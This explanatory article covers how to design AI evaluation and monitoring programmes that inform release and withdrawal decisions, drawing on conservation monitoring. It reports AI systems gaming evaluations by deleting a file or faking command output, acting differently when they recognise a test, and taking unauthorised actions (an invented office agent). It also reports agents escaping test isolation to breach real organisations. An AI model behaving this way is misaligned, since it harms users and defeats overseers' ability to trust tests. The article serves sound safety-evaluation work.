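# Designing AI evaluation programmes whose results inform later deployment decisions

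## Evaluation programmes and the decisions they serve

An AI evaluation programme is a planned series of tests and observations of AI systems that starts before a system's release and continues well after it. AI developers, government institutes and specialist testing firms run such programmes. The results should help someone decide whether to release the system to the public, limit it to a small group of customers or keep it within the company, and later whether it should stay available. Much of the theory of how to design these programmes comes from the management of wildlife and other natural resources and from the study of organisations.

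### Basic terms

An *evaluation* is a planned test of what an AI system can do or tends to do under stated conditions. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) defines it as assessing a system's output in a specific context and under specific constraints, usually for a specific purpose. The paper draws on experience at Pattern Labs (now Irregular), a firm that builds evaluations for AI companies and governments. A test of whether a system can write working malware on request measures a capability, while a test of how often it deletes files that nobody asked it to touch measures a tendency. Wei (2025), in *Policy-Oriented AI Evaluations*, counts both as evaluations, though his team at the think tank RAND works mostly on capabilities.

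*Monitoring* is repeated observation of a system over time, including its behaviour in real use. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, defines the term more broadly as any measurement of a system that is in at least partial working operation. Under this definition, an evaluation of a live product is also monitoring. The paper also explains that testing before release is not enough, because those tests mostly take place in controlled settings, the same input can produce different outputs, and no test set covers everything users will try.

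A *deployment decision* is a choice about who may use an AI system and with what access and safeguards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) places this decision at the end of a loop also used in other safety-critical industries. The organisation compares the estimated risk with criteria it chose earlier. If the risk meets the criteria, the organisation proceeds to release; if not, it reduces the risk and assesses it again. In practice, the organisation has more than these two options and continues to make deployment decisions after release.

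### What a developer or regulator can do

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises a scale of release options by the researcher Irene Solaiman that runs from a fully closed system, through staged and hosted access, to downloadable weights (the numerical parameters of an AI model) and full openness. Developers lose some control with each step towards openness. Six actions account for most of the deployment decisions that evaluations need to inform.

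| Action | Who can use the system | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Full release | Anyone, through a hosted service or by downloading the weights | Change or close a hosted service, but not recall downloaded weights |
| Staged release | Successively larger groups, with a decision between stages | Stop before the next group gets access |
| Restricted access | Approved users only, or everyone with some capabilities blocked | Watch how people use the system, then widen or revoke access |
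| Internal use only | The developer's own staff and systems | Release later, or never |
| Hold | Nobody new, until more evidence or better safeguards exist | Choose any of the other actions |
| Withdrawal | Nobody; existing users lose access | Repair the system and resume |

The last column matters for how much evidence a developer needs beforehand. Publishing weights is nearly irreversible, so the developer needs the evidence first. With a staged release, the developer can gather some of the evidence along the way. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends staged release to fix problems and gain confidence before a more capable model reaches a wider audience.

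The decision to use a model internally is easy to overlook because outsiders don't see it being made. A company's staff may use a powerful model for months before any customer does. Of the 20 AI researchers who gave a clear answer on this point in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and only a fifth expected public deployment. One participant called internal-only deployment a big risk factor because outsiders would have less information about it.

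Regulators have other powers. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) includes deployment approval, licensing or filing among its indicators, along with actual suspension or restriction measures. Cloud providers and customers also make decisions, and *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) sets out what evidence each decision owner should collect and what actions it can take. For instance, a cloud provider can impose identity checks or rate limits, and a business adopting AI can choose between a hosted model and one on its own premises. The same paper says a release memorandum should define what would reopen the decision, which assumes there will be another decision.

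### How a programme differs from a single test

Unlike a one-off test, which informs one decision about one version of a system, an evaluation programme informs a series of decisions, many of them about AI models that did not exist when the programme began.

Zhang and Esposito (2026) show what repeated evaluation adds in *Reliability of AI Agents*, a study of an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with some independence) that conducts live job interviews by voice and video. Between March and August 2026, human reviewers scored 2,611 recorded interviews in 14 batches. The raw scores stopped rising when a second, stricter reviewer joined in May, and a manager reading them would have concluded that the agent had stopped improving. Because both reviewers scored parts of the same batches, Zhang and Esposito could separate the reviewers' severity from the agent's performance. The reviewers'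 severity differed by 0.79 standard deviations, and after adjusting for this, the agent's reliability had risen by 0.53 standard deviations over the period.

In their data, the agent's reliability also changed between logged software updates. At the estimated rate of change, an old score became too uncertain to be much use after about five weeks, though Zhang and Esposito call that figure imprecise and attribute it to a few sudden changes. This working paper covers one product, and without a comparison group it cannot show that the evaluation programme caused the improvement. It does show how a firm with a single batch of scores, or with a new reviewer for each batch, could misjudge its own agent.

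A programme also changes what counts as a useful result. *From More to Better* (Chou, Schultzberg and colleagues, 2026) reports on a roundtable of researchers from universities and technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. It distinguishes learning from launching. An experiment that gives no reason to launch a feature can still rule out the team's explanation of how the feature works, and so change what the team tries next. Netflix runs some experiments that will not lead to a launch whatever the result.

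Gugerty and Karlan (2018) reach a similar view on grounds of cost in *Ten Reasons Not to Measure Impact*. They argue that an impact evaluation of an anti-poverty programme is almost never worth its cost if the results will be used only once. The evaluations they favour are randomised trials, which are expensive. An inexpensive automated test of an AI model is easier to justify for a single use, but a trial with human participants may not be.

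### The two-results test

A designer can check whether an evaluation informs a decision by naming two results it could plausibly produce and writing down what the organisation would do after each. If the action is the same both times, the evaluation does not inform that decision. Gugerty and Karlan write in *Measuring Impact Isn't for Everyone*, published in Stanford Social Innovation Review, that collecting information wastes time and money when every possible finding leads to the same decision. Their later article adds that the organisation needs both the resources and the commitment to take the action.

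Formally, let $a^*(r)$ be the best action after result $r$. The evaluation has value for the decision only if $a^*(r_1) \neq a^*(r_2)$ for at least two results that could occur. Zhang and Esposito prove the equivalent for repairs to a deployed agent, showing that a finding has no value exactly when the best repair is the same under every finding. This is true for a firm with no engineers free to repair anything, so its evaluations use resources without changing what it does. It is also true for a firm that can repair everything for free, since it would fix every fault regardless. Findings have value between these extremes, such as when a firm has time to repair only one of two candidate faults and needs to know which is worse.

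Evaluations can inform actions other than release decisions. Chou and colleagues want every evaluation to have a clear role in decision-making, but for some that role is helping developers find and fix a weakness. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which covers how to report evaluations, proposes that evaluators state which outcomes would trigger which actions. Its examples include redesign and closer monitoring as well as whether to ship.

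Suppose a new AI model scores 84 on a public ranking. If it had scored 81 instead, the people deciding on release would probably have made the same decision. Wei complains that many evaluations "just spit out a number" with no link to a concrete account of risk or to anything a policymaker could do about it. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification* (2026) finds the same gap among organisations deciding whether to adopt AI, because the usual methods measure model capability and leave out what happens in the workplace. The score may still matter to a product team choosing between two versions, which may simply ship the higher-scoring one. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026) observes that evaluations tend to mirror the audience they serve, at present mostly developers and product teams. Any judgement of whether a score is useful therefore needs to name the decision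 and who makes it.

A **dangerous-capability test** measures an ability that could help someone cause serious harm, such as finding flaws in software that runs a power grid. Its result can often change a deployment decision, because companies have attached actions to it in advance. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes how companies specify capability thresholds, levels of measured ability above which extra scrutiny and safeguards follow. A model that scores below the threshold is released with the ordinary safeguards. If everyone already knows which side of the threshold the model will fall on, however, the test won't affect the decision.

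Passing an evaluation does not guarantee quality either. Gekker and colleagues describe a debugging task that scored an AI system on how closely its output matched the contents of a file. The system deleted the file, returned nothing, and received a nearly perfect score. Decision-makers would act on a score like that, and quite possibly take the wrong action.

**A count of incidents.** Say that users reported 40 failures last month and 80 this month. Withdrawal might seem the obvious response, but Zhang and Esposito model the number of complaints in week $t$ as

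$$C_t = \pi_t V_t \phi(\theta_t) + u_t$$

where $V_t$ is the number of sessions, $\phi(\theta_t)$ the chance that a session fails given the agent's reliability $\theta_t$, $\pi_t$ the chance that a user who meets a failure reports it, and $u_t$ noise. A doubled count could mean twice as many failures per session, or twice as many sessions, or users who complain more readily. Those causes call for different actions, so the bare count fails the test. In their own case the number of interviews came close to doubling between March and September. They therefore compared tickets about interviews with tickets about unrelated technical issues, found that the ratio fell by about 10% a month, and claimed only that the direction matched the reviewers' scores.

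*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* points out a further weakness of public incident databases. Participation is voluntary, so nobody knows what share of incidents they hold. A single incident can inform a deployment decision better than a count, for example when a developer has committed to suspending access after one confirmed case of a certain kind.

### The order of design

Gekker and colleagues propose four steps to take before anyone writes a test. Their example is an official who must decide whether to allow deployment of an AI system that might enable software developers without security training to attack critical infrastructure.

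1. **Decision.** The designers ask who will use the results and for what. In the example, experts will analyse the results and then decide, so the evaluation does not have to yield an automatic verdict. The official cares about the coming year and about one jurisdiction.
2. **Threat model and risk scenarios.** A threat model is an account of how harm could come about, here through developers who attack their own employer's systems. A risk scenario makes it specific by adding a target, a time frame and other details. If the jurisdiction has no nuclear plants, the designers can drop every nuclear scenario.
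3. **Critical capability.** Next comes the measurable ability that would make the most difference to the attacker. General programming skill drops out, since these attackers already have it, and so does researching the target from outside. What remains is moving from one machine to another inside the network while still able to run malicious code.
4. **Threshold.** Finally the designers fix the level at which the capability becomes dangerous. In the example, the AI system crosses it by producing code that spreads through the network and does damage, such as wiping a server, in 10% of attempts.

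The decision comes first because every later choice depends on it. The official's one-year horizon and single jurisdiction had already shortened the list of scenarios before anyone discussed attack techniques. The decision also determines which risk to measure. Someone asking whether a model adds anything to what attackers can already find needs the *marginal* risk, the increase over existing tools. If the question is whether to release the model with its safeguards in place, the relevant measure is the *residual* risk, which is what remains if those safeguards hold. The scoring method depends on the decision too. All-or-nothing scoring suits concerns about AI systems acting alone, but when the concern is help for human attackers, a system that completes most of the steps and fails the last may already be dangerous.

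Gekker and colleagues give an example of the problem with starting from whatever tests are available. Several groups have measured AI models' hacking ability with puzzles from CSAW, a student-friendly security competition, but some of these puzzles test general computer science and have little to do with attacking anything. A high score on those would be weak evidence that a model is dangerous. Irregular's *Best Practices for Evaluations and Evaluation Suites* reduces the first step to a question, "evaluating them for what?", and advises having the difficult arguments during design, before there are any results.

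This advice comes from practitioners. Gekker and colleagues say that it still needs experimental validation, and nobody has compared programmes built in this order with programmes built in another. The order is also not strict. They accept that no one can list every threat model at the start, and expect designers to revise the list. Release also forces some revision. In an example from Chou and colleagues, a two-week trial of a coding agent covers routine debugging, but users then adopt the agent for moving whole codebases to new platforms. More debugging data would not show how the agent performs on that task, so the designers have to go back to the decision and ask what it now depends on.

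### An invented example

The following example and its numbers are invented. A developer has built an agent that handles office tasks such as sorting files and answering routine messages. Occasionally the agent acts without the user's permission, by sending a message nobody approved or deleting a file outside the task. In the developer's evaluation before release, this happened in 1 of every 10,000 tasks. The developer must now choose between a limited release to a small group of customers and a wide release to everyone.

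Two hypotheses (claims that predict some results and rule out others) compete over what will happen in real use.

- **Hypothesis A:** the rate in use equals the tested rate, 1 in 10,000 tasks.
- **Hypothesis B:** the rate in use is ten times higher, 1 in 1,000 tasks.

Hypothesis B is plausible. Rao and colleagues note that even after extensive testing, AI models do not always perform in the real world as the tests led people to expect, and that some models can detect an evaluation and so may behave differently outside one. In favour of hypothesis A, the tested rate is the only figure the developer has measured. Before collecting more data, the developer gives each hypothesis a probability of 0.5. It would choose the wide release if it knew A was true and the limited release if it knew B was true.

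## Conceptual models of how an AI system could cause harm

The developer of the office agent knows how often the agent acted without permission in testing and has two hypotheses about how often it will do so in real use. The developer can't tell what to measure next because it has no account of why the rate in real use might differ from the rate in testing. A *conceptual model* is such an account. It sets out explicitly, often in a diagram, the causal steps from a system's properties to the outcomes that matter.

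### What a conceptual model contains

A conceptual model of an AI system covers the system's properties (what it can do and which tools it has), its behaviour, the setting in which people use it, the safeguards around it and the outcomes for people. Arrows show which of these affects which. In one example, a user asks an AI model that can find software flaws to examine a company's payment system. A filter fails to block the request, the model finds an unrepaired flaw, and the user breaks in through it. Each arrow in this chain rests on an assumption, such as that the user could not have found the flaw with existing tools. If that assumption is false, withholding the AI model would prevent little harm.

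A list of metrics does not show cause and effect, so a developer can track 30 test scores without explaining how a change in any of them would lead to someone getting hurt.

*Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes measurement models, which are statistical models that link something unobservable, such as the risk that a person will reoffend, to observable data, such as criminal history. Someone first has to decide that criminal history belongs in the equation, and why, and a conceptual model records that reasoning.

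A conceptual model describes how an AI system could cause harm, without arguing that the system is safe or unsafe. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured and defensible argument that a system is safe enough to deploy in a given context. *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* notes that aviation and nuclear power already use such arguments. A diagram showing six ways an agent could destroy a customer's files could be an excellent conceptual model and still be the basis of a very weak safety case.

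### Why ecologists begin with one

Ecologists have long seen monitoring programmes collect data for years without informing anything. *The science and application of ecological monitoring* (Lindenmayer and Likens, 2010) cites more than 55 programmes on New Zealand grasslands, nearly half of which never reported results. It also cites about $15 billion of river restoration in the United States, where around 90% of projects had no assessment of whether they worked.

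Lindenmayer and Likens trace many of these failures to programmes that began without a question. Teams that cannot agree on what to measure often end up with a "laundry list" of measurements, which costs too much and leads them to measure many things badly. Other teams choose an indicator species. Lindenmayer and Likens found that researchers had proposed over 55 major groups of organisms as indicators, from viruses to mammals, and had very rarely explained what the group was supposed to indicate. An AI developer that adopts a benchmark because other developers report it is similarly choosing a measure without establishing what it indicates.

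Their remedy is to draw a conceptual model at the start, so that scientists and managers have to agree on how the system works and what might happen if they intervene. The model yields predictions that the data can contradict, and it has to change over time. In 2009 the two had proposed "adaptive monitoring", in which a programme's questions evolve without breaking the continuity of its records. They warn that a conceptual model can fail by being too detailed, too vague or irrelevant to the site.

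Reynolds, Knutson and colleagues (2016) go further in *A road map for designing and implementing a biological monitoring program*, calling the conceptual model the "intellectual foundation" of a programme. They want one even for programmes that only track trends, because a trend is hard to interpret if nobody measured the main causes of change. Both papers draw on wide reading and long practice, but Lindenmayer and Likens say they did not carry out a systematic review, so their work cannot show how much a conceptual model improves a programme's chances of success.

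### From causal links to measurements

Reynolds and colleagues show how to turn a diagram into a list of things to measure, using the example of managers who want to sustain a moose population.

1. The managers draw an *influence diagram* of everything that affects the population. It includes habitat, disease, predators and extreme weather, along with four possible actions: controlling predators, setting hunting rules, vaccinating the herd and managing fire.
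2. They trace one action through the diagram to get a *results chain*. Vaccinating in autumn reduces brucellosis, a bacterial disease. More males then survive the winter and females are healthier, so each female produces more calves and the population grows.
3. For each link they pick a characteristic that should change if the link holds, such as disease incidence, winter survival or productivity.
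4. They decide how to measure it and what value would count as success. For productivity this is the number of calves per cow, with a target above 0.5.

The intermediate measurements are useful when the action fails. Suppose the managers vaccinate the herd and the population does not grow. Data on disease and calf survival would show whether the vaccine failed or whether it worked and wolves took the extra calves. The managers would need to act differently in each case, and a count of moose would not tell them which had happened.

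People often cannot measure the characteristic they care about directly, so they use a proxy. Fishery managers may have to judge the health of fish by weight divided by length. Similarly, AI evaluators sometimes use a hacking puzzle in place of a real attack.

Reynolds and colleagues also use the diagram to distinguish four kinds of uncertainty. The environment varies by chance, managers cannot apply an action perfectly (some moose escape vaccination), measurements are imprecise, and the diagram itself may be wrong. They call the last *structural uncertainty*. For an AI system, the equivalents would be changes in what users ask for, safeguards that do not reach every user, missed incidents, and a mistaken account of how harm happens. Repeating the same test makes the score more precise but does not reduce structural uncertainty, because the score may have little to do with the harm.

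### The insider attack

Gekker and colleagues apply this kind of reasoning to their official's worry that insiders, namely software developers, might attack their own employer. The scenario is a chain of events. An employee with a grievance asks the AI system for malicious code and runs it on a machine at work. The code spreads to other machines without setting off an alarm, then wipes a server, and the service stops.

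For each step, the designers ask whether this attacker needs help with it. An employee can already program and knows the infrastructure, so they exclude general coding help and research on the target. They then look for capabilities that are a bottleneck for the attacker, make up the hardest part of the work or allow attacks on a much larger scale. The only step left is *lateral movement*, in which the code spreads between machines. A developer with no security training is unlikely to manage this alone.

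The test depends on the setting and its safeguards. Code that most basic security products would catch is unlikely to do damage in a monitored network. Gekker and colleagues therefore suggest one possible threshold, which is code that standard security products would probably miss when it runs inside the network. Evaluators can test the code against the products that infrastructure operators in the jurisdiction must install.

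If the official were worried about outsiders instead, research on the target would return to the list, along with the ability to break in. A low score on the insider tests would then be a poor reason to allow deployment. Someone who sees only the score cannot know this, so evaluators have to report the scenario with the result.

### The office agent

The same method works for the invented office agent, using details that are also invented. Some of the tasks users give the agent contain an opening to overstep, such as a vague instruction or access to a shared folder. Given an opening, the agent sometimes acts without permission. Users can undo an action for a limited time. If they don't do so in time, the customer loses a file or a confidential message reaches the wrong person.

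| Link | Assumption behind it | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| A task contains an opening | Test tasks contain openings as often as real tasks do | Share of real tasks with vague instructions or excess access |
| The agent acts on the opening | The agent behaves the same way whether or not it recognises a test | Unauthorised actions per opening, in tests and in use |
| The user does not undo the action in time | Users notice what the agent did | Share of unauthorised actions that users reverse |
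| The customer suffers lasting damage | The first customers resemble later ones | Type and cost of damage, by kind of customer |

Let $o$ be the share of tasks with an opening and $a$ the chance that the agent acts on one. The rate of unauthorised actions per task is then

$$r = o \times a$$

Suppose 1 in 100 test tasks had an opening to cause harm and the agent acted on 1 in 100 of those openings, which gives the tested rate of 1 in 10,000. Hypothesis B, a rate of 1 in 1,000, could be true for two reasons. Real tasks might contain ten times as many openings, or the agent might act on openings ten times as often when it doesn't recognise a test. In the first case, the developer could restrict which folders the agent can reach. In the second, the developer would have to change the agent's behaviour or monitor it more closely, and would have reason to distrust its other test results.

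The third link could also change the decision. If users reverse nine out of ten unauthorised actions in time, 1 lasting error remains per 10,000 tasks under hypothesis B, the same rate as under hypothesis A without an undo feature. A developer that measured only $r$ would miss this.

### Declaring the assumptions

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that developers should have to state and defend assumptions like those in the table. They challenge the common inference that an AI model is safe to deploy because evaluators tried and failed to get it to do something dangerous. This inference holds only if three further claims are true.

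Evaluations can show that an AI model is unable to cause harm only if three assumptions hold. The evaluators must have drawn out the model's full ability, a step practitioners call *elicitation*. The test tasks must be valid proxies, so that a model that fails them could not succeed at the real task by another route. The evaluators must also have considered every relevant way of causing harm. Barnett and Thiergart think developers could potentially defend all three assumptions for misuse by people, given enough expertise and better access to the model than attackers have. They see no clear way to do so for AI systems acting on their own, since such a system might use a method that no human thought of, or deliberately underperform.

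Predictions about future AI models need more assumptions. A developer that relies on early warning signs assumes that a milder capability always appears before the dangerous one, and long enough before it for a test to be run in between. Barnett and Thiergart say that no one can currently justify this assumption.

They propose that regulators require developers to publish their assumptions and justifications, except where publication would tip off attackers, and that outside experts review them. If the justifications are inadequate, development should stop. They judge that many of these assumptions have no good justification at present, so a strict version of the rule would halt a good deal of work on the most capable systems. Regulators could require publication without also requiring development to stop. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026)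 proposes that assessors decide how much evidence to require based on how severe errors would be, who would suffer them, whether they could be reversed and what the alternatives are. It adds that an action can sometimes be justified without ruling out every other explanation. On this view, the office agent's developer would need less evidence for a limited release, which it can stop, than for a wide one.

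In a sequel, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations can establish a lower bound on an AI model's capabilities but not an upper bound. Their best example concerns buffer overflows, a type of programming error that attackers exploit. On one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of them. Other researchers then gave the same model better supporting software, and it exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% in several.

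Treating success at a task as a lower bound on an AI model's capability also requires an assumption, that the model succeeded by using that capability. Barnett and Thiergart write that success conclusively establishes the capability, but Gekker and colleagues describe a model that had to extract hidden text from a file. It wrote out a command and its output without running anything, then submitted the correct answer. The task had evidently been in its training data, so its success was evidence of memory more than of skill.

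The sequel makes a similar point about tendencies. Evaluators can place an AI system in a situation where it could apparently do harm unnoticed. Misbehaviour gives them a definite finding, but good behaviour may mean either that the system is trustworthy or that it recognised the test. For the official in the insider example, a genuine success is therefore a strong reason to restrict access, while a failure supports release only as far as the assumptions behind it hold.

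### An assumption that failed

In several 2026 evaluations of hacking ability, the evaluators wrongly believed that the test environments were isolated from the outside world, and the AI agents under test reached the systems of real organisations. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that an OpenAI model targeted Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to complete a task. The magazine also reported that Anthropic's Claude had escaped testing and breached three companies.

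Earlier work often discussed isolation, but mostly as a threat to realism. Gekker and colleagues list it among common flaws because real attackers have internet access and an isolated agent does not. Barnett and Thiergart do not include the isolation of the test environment among the ten assumptions they name in *Declare and Justify*, although they call the list incomplete and mention elsewhere that an AI model might break out of containment. In these cases the test was itself a route to harm, which is easy to leave out of a conceptual model that starts at release. If the designers had included isolation as a link in the model, they could have asked how they would know if it failed, and tested the boundary before they tested the agent.

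OpenAI has since begun to do this. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the first changes. The company paused work in its research clusters that let its most capable models run code or use tools with internet access. It then let individual workloads resume after review, with stronger isolation, tighter network limits and continuous security testing. It also extended automated monitoring to more tool use and aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. The company expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that an alert about a serious security violation is false. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

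OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that by October the company had moved to offline environments for training and evaluation and was using its strongest AI models to attack those environments' boundaries. The reported findings concern escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between tasks meant to be separate. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) concludes that the company should not rely on isolation alone and describes further layers, including monitoring of all internal use that involves tools.

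These accounts come from OpenAI or from press coverage of its announcements, so they are evidence of what the company says it changed. They do show that something previously assumed is now measured as a variable. However, an agent that works offline is less like a real attacker, so the change makes the realism problem that Gekker and colleagues raised harder to solve.

### What OpenAI asks of a safety case

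OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, extends this approach from one assumption to a whole training run. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains an AI model by rewarding successful attempts. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

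The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practice and the investigation of incidents. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* gives the details, and many of them protect an assumption that another safeguard depends on:

- Developers should track how often an AI model recognises that it is being tested, and set levels at which the run cannot proceed. Without this, good behaviour in tests might not carry over to real use.
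- Automated graders should not see the AI model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training doesn't teach it to hide its intentions from the monitors that read this reasoning.
- Developers should attack their own test environments with versions of the AI model taken from the run in progress.
- Records of what agents did should go into storage that nobody can alter, so that investigators can rely on them.

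The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to internal or external deployment. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz was unsure the guidelines would be enough but thought full implementation would put the industry "miles ahead" of current practice. OpenAI says in its November post that it now requires a safety review before an AI model moves from research to internal use, and another before external release.

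### What a conceptual model leaves out

A conceptual model may also narrow its users' attention. Once a team agrees on a diagram, it measures what is in the diagram and takes longer to notice harms that arise in other ways. Barnett and Thiergart consider this a basic limit of evaluation. They point out that AI models learn from data far more varied than any person's experience, and suggest that a language model also trained on genetic data might spot a biological threat that human experts had missed. Kasirzadeh notes that safety frameworks tend to assess one AI model at a time, but harm could come from several models interacting or from a long chain of indirect causes.

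A team can keep more than one conceptual model of the same process. Lindenmayer and Likens observe that two or more models may compete, and that the differences between them can show which data would help to decide between them. For the office agent, messier tasks might explain a higher error rate in one diagram, while the agent's recognition of tests might explain it in another. Counting unauthorised actions per opportunity would help to separate the two explanations. The team can then shift its confidence between the diagrams as results come in.

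This reply works less well when everyone shares the same blind spot. Two teams could have disagreed completely about how an AI agent attacks a network and still both assumed that the test network was sealed. Rival diagrams help more when they are drawn by people with different experience, such as the outside experts whom Barnett and Thiergart want to review developers' assumptions. A programme also needs some broad monitoring that does not depend on any of the diagrams. Evaluators working without a conceptual model would still rely on the same assumption, and a reviewer would have no diagram in which to notice that the assumption had been left out.

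## Monitoring to test hypotheses and monitoring for surprises

Broad monitoring and hypothesis tests compete for the same money and staff, and ecologists have disagreed about how to divide the budget between them. Nichols and Williams (2006), in *Monitoring for conservation*, argued that new monitoring programmes should start from hypotheses. Wintle, Runge and Bekessy (2010), in *Allocating monitoring effort in the face of unknown unknowns*, replied that paying for monitoring without a hypothesis can also be rational, and worked out when it is.

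### The case for starting from hypotheses

Nichols and Williams drew on *Strong inference*, a 1964 paper in which John Platt argued that scientists learn fastest when they set out several competing hypotheses and then run the experiment most likely to eliminate some of them. He complained of fields where "we measure, we define, we compute, we analyze, but we do not exclude". He thought biologists were especially at risk of this, because they can spend decades recording the endless detail of living things without settling anything.

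Nichols and Williams applied this to conservation. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People monitor wildlife in order to conserve it, and conserving it means choosing between actions.
2. To choose well, managers need to predict what each action would do, and there are usually several rival predictions.
3. Data separate rival predictions faster if someone designed the data collection for that purpose.
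4. Conservation has far more needs than money.
5. Monitoring should therefore be designed around hypotheses about what managers could do.

They call this *targeted monitoring*. *Surveillance monitoring* has no prior hypothesis to guide it. A targeted programme can cover a continent and dozens of species, so scale does not distinguish the two.

Nichols and Williams accept that surveillance produces some useful information, and they do not want to abolish every existing programme. They object that it produces less than the same money would buy elsewhere. Their argument depends mostly on the third premise, which is hard to dispute when the question is already known. The premise doesn't cover questions that nobody has thought of yet, and Wintle and colleagues later disagreed with Nichols and Williams about these.

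One programme can both test hypotheses and monitor for surprises. Suppose managers want to know whether a species depends on a certain type of habitat. Nichols and Williams would put most of the sampling effort into places with a lot of that habitat and places with very little, because the hypotheses make different predictions there. They would also sample the places in between, but less intensively, as a form of surveillance.

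### Waiting for a trend

Nichols and Williams object to the whole two-step procedure usually used in wildlife surveillance. In this procedure, scientists count a species until a statistical test shows a significant decline, and then managers either act or commission research into the cause.

They think it misuses significance tests. Someone using such a test assumes that nothing has changed unless the data strongly contradict this. That caution suits a scientist reporting a discovery, but a manager has to weigh the consequences of acting needlessly against those of doing nothing while a population collapses, and the test takes neither into account. A significant result also doesn't show which action to take.

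Another problem is that detecting a significant decline often takes several years of counts, and by then the species may be much closer to extinction.

The same thing could happen with the invented office agent. Suppose the developer releases it to a few customers and decides to act only if the rate of unauthorised actions is significantly above the tested rate of 1 in 10,000, at the usual 5% level. After 1,000 tasks, a significant result would require two unauthorised actions. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, as under hypothesis B, the chance of seeing at least two is only 26%, so the developer would probably conclude that nothing was wrong. It would need about 3,000 tasks to have an 80% chance of a significant result. Yet exactly one unauthorised action in the first 1,000 tasks is four times as likely under hypothesis B as under hypothesis A, which could be reason enough to delay the wide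 release.

Nichols and Williams also object that a surveillance programme followed by a separate study of causes and remedies can easily cost more than a programme that covered both from the start. They doubt that research into causes is always the right next step. Knowing why a population fell often helps, but managers need an action that reverses the fall, and they can sometimes find one without knowing the cause.

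Nichols and Williams dispute the claim that trends from surveillance help to set priorities. They argue that broad surveys are weakest on species that are neither common nor widespread, which are the ones most in need of attention. US officials considering whether to list certain species as endangered found surveillance results of little use. An average score on a large AI benchmark has a similar weakness, because it reveals little about a failure that happens once in 10,000 tasks.

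The better argument for surveillance is that it catches problems nobody expected. Nichols and Williams concede that it has, for example when it revealed the decline of farmland birds in Britain. They answer that no programme can be relied on to catch surprises, and that targeted programmes catch some too. A survey used to set duck-hunting rules in North America also detected an unexpected fall in the number of pintail ducks.

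They admit that their advice is hard to follow, because someone has to come up with detailed hypotheses. In places that scientists have barely studied, some surveillance may be needed first, but even there, theory from elsewhere can help. Researchers in India used basic knowledge of predators and prey to predict that tiger density would depend mostly on prey density. They designed a monitoring programme to test this prediction and found evidence for it. Conservationists then worked to increase prey numbers in selected areas, for instance by reducing poaching.

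### Monitoring that the law requires

Often nobody chooses between the two approaches, because a government has ordered the monitoring. Lindenmayer and Likens divide programmes into three kinds:

- **Passive monitoring** has no question or study design behind it, and little reason beyond curiosity.
- **Mandated monitoring** collects data that a law or political directive requires, usually to identify trends.
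- **Question-driven monitoring** starts from a conceptual model and tests predictions made in advance.

Question-driven monitoring is close to what Nichols and Williams call targeted monitoring. Mandated programmes tend to be large, so they can describe a whole country coarsely, but they may not explain why anything changed. Question-driven programmes can explain a change at a few sites, but the explanation may not hold in another region. Lindenmayer and Likens would like mandated programmes to borrow more from question-driven ones.

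The European Union's AI Act contains a mandate of this kind, for what it calls post-market monitoring. Article 72 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse data on each system's performance throughout its lifetime, so that they can check whether it still complies with the Act. Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents to the authorities.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the timetable in July 2026. Its preamble cites late technical standards and a heavier compliance burden than expected. For AI systems covered by existing EU product-safety law, however, the amendment brought the monitoring duties forward. Both articles have applied to providers of these systems since 2 August 2026, according to *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, a page in Digital Policy Alert's policy tracker. According to the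 tracker, the original proposal allowed delays only in the part of the Act that sets the main requirements for high-risk systems. Some providers may therefore have to monitor a system before it has to meet those requirements. Until then, a finding that the system falls short may not oblige anyone to act, although serious incidents still have to be reported.

The AI Act leaves room for a provider to track a few averages every quarter, or to write down how it expects the system to fail and check for those failures. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists a voluntary template for post-market monitoring among the planned guidance.

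Elsewhere the amended Act ties monitoring more closely to action. Its preamble discusses a new ban on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent. It suggests that providers who keep control of their systems, for example through a website, could track cases of misuse. If users get around the safeguards, providers should take reasonable measures to correct the problem. This monitoring addresses a specific question, whether people are getting around the safeguards, and the answer determines whether the provider should act.

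### A budget for surprises

Wintle and colleagues agree with much of the criticism of surveillance. They point out, though, that no programme can catch every surprise, so surveillance should be judged by how much it raises the chance of catching one and how much that would be worth.

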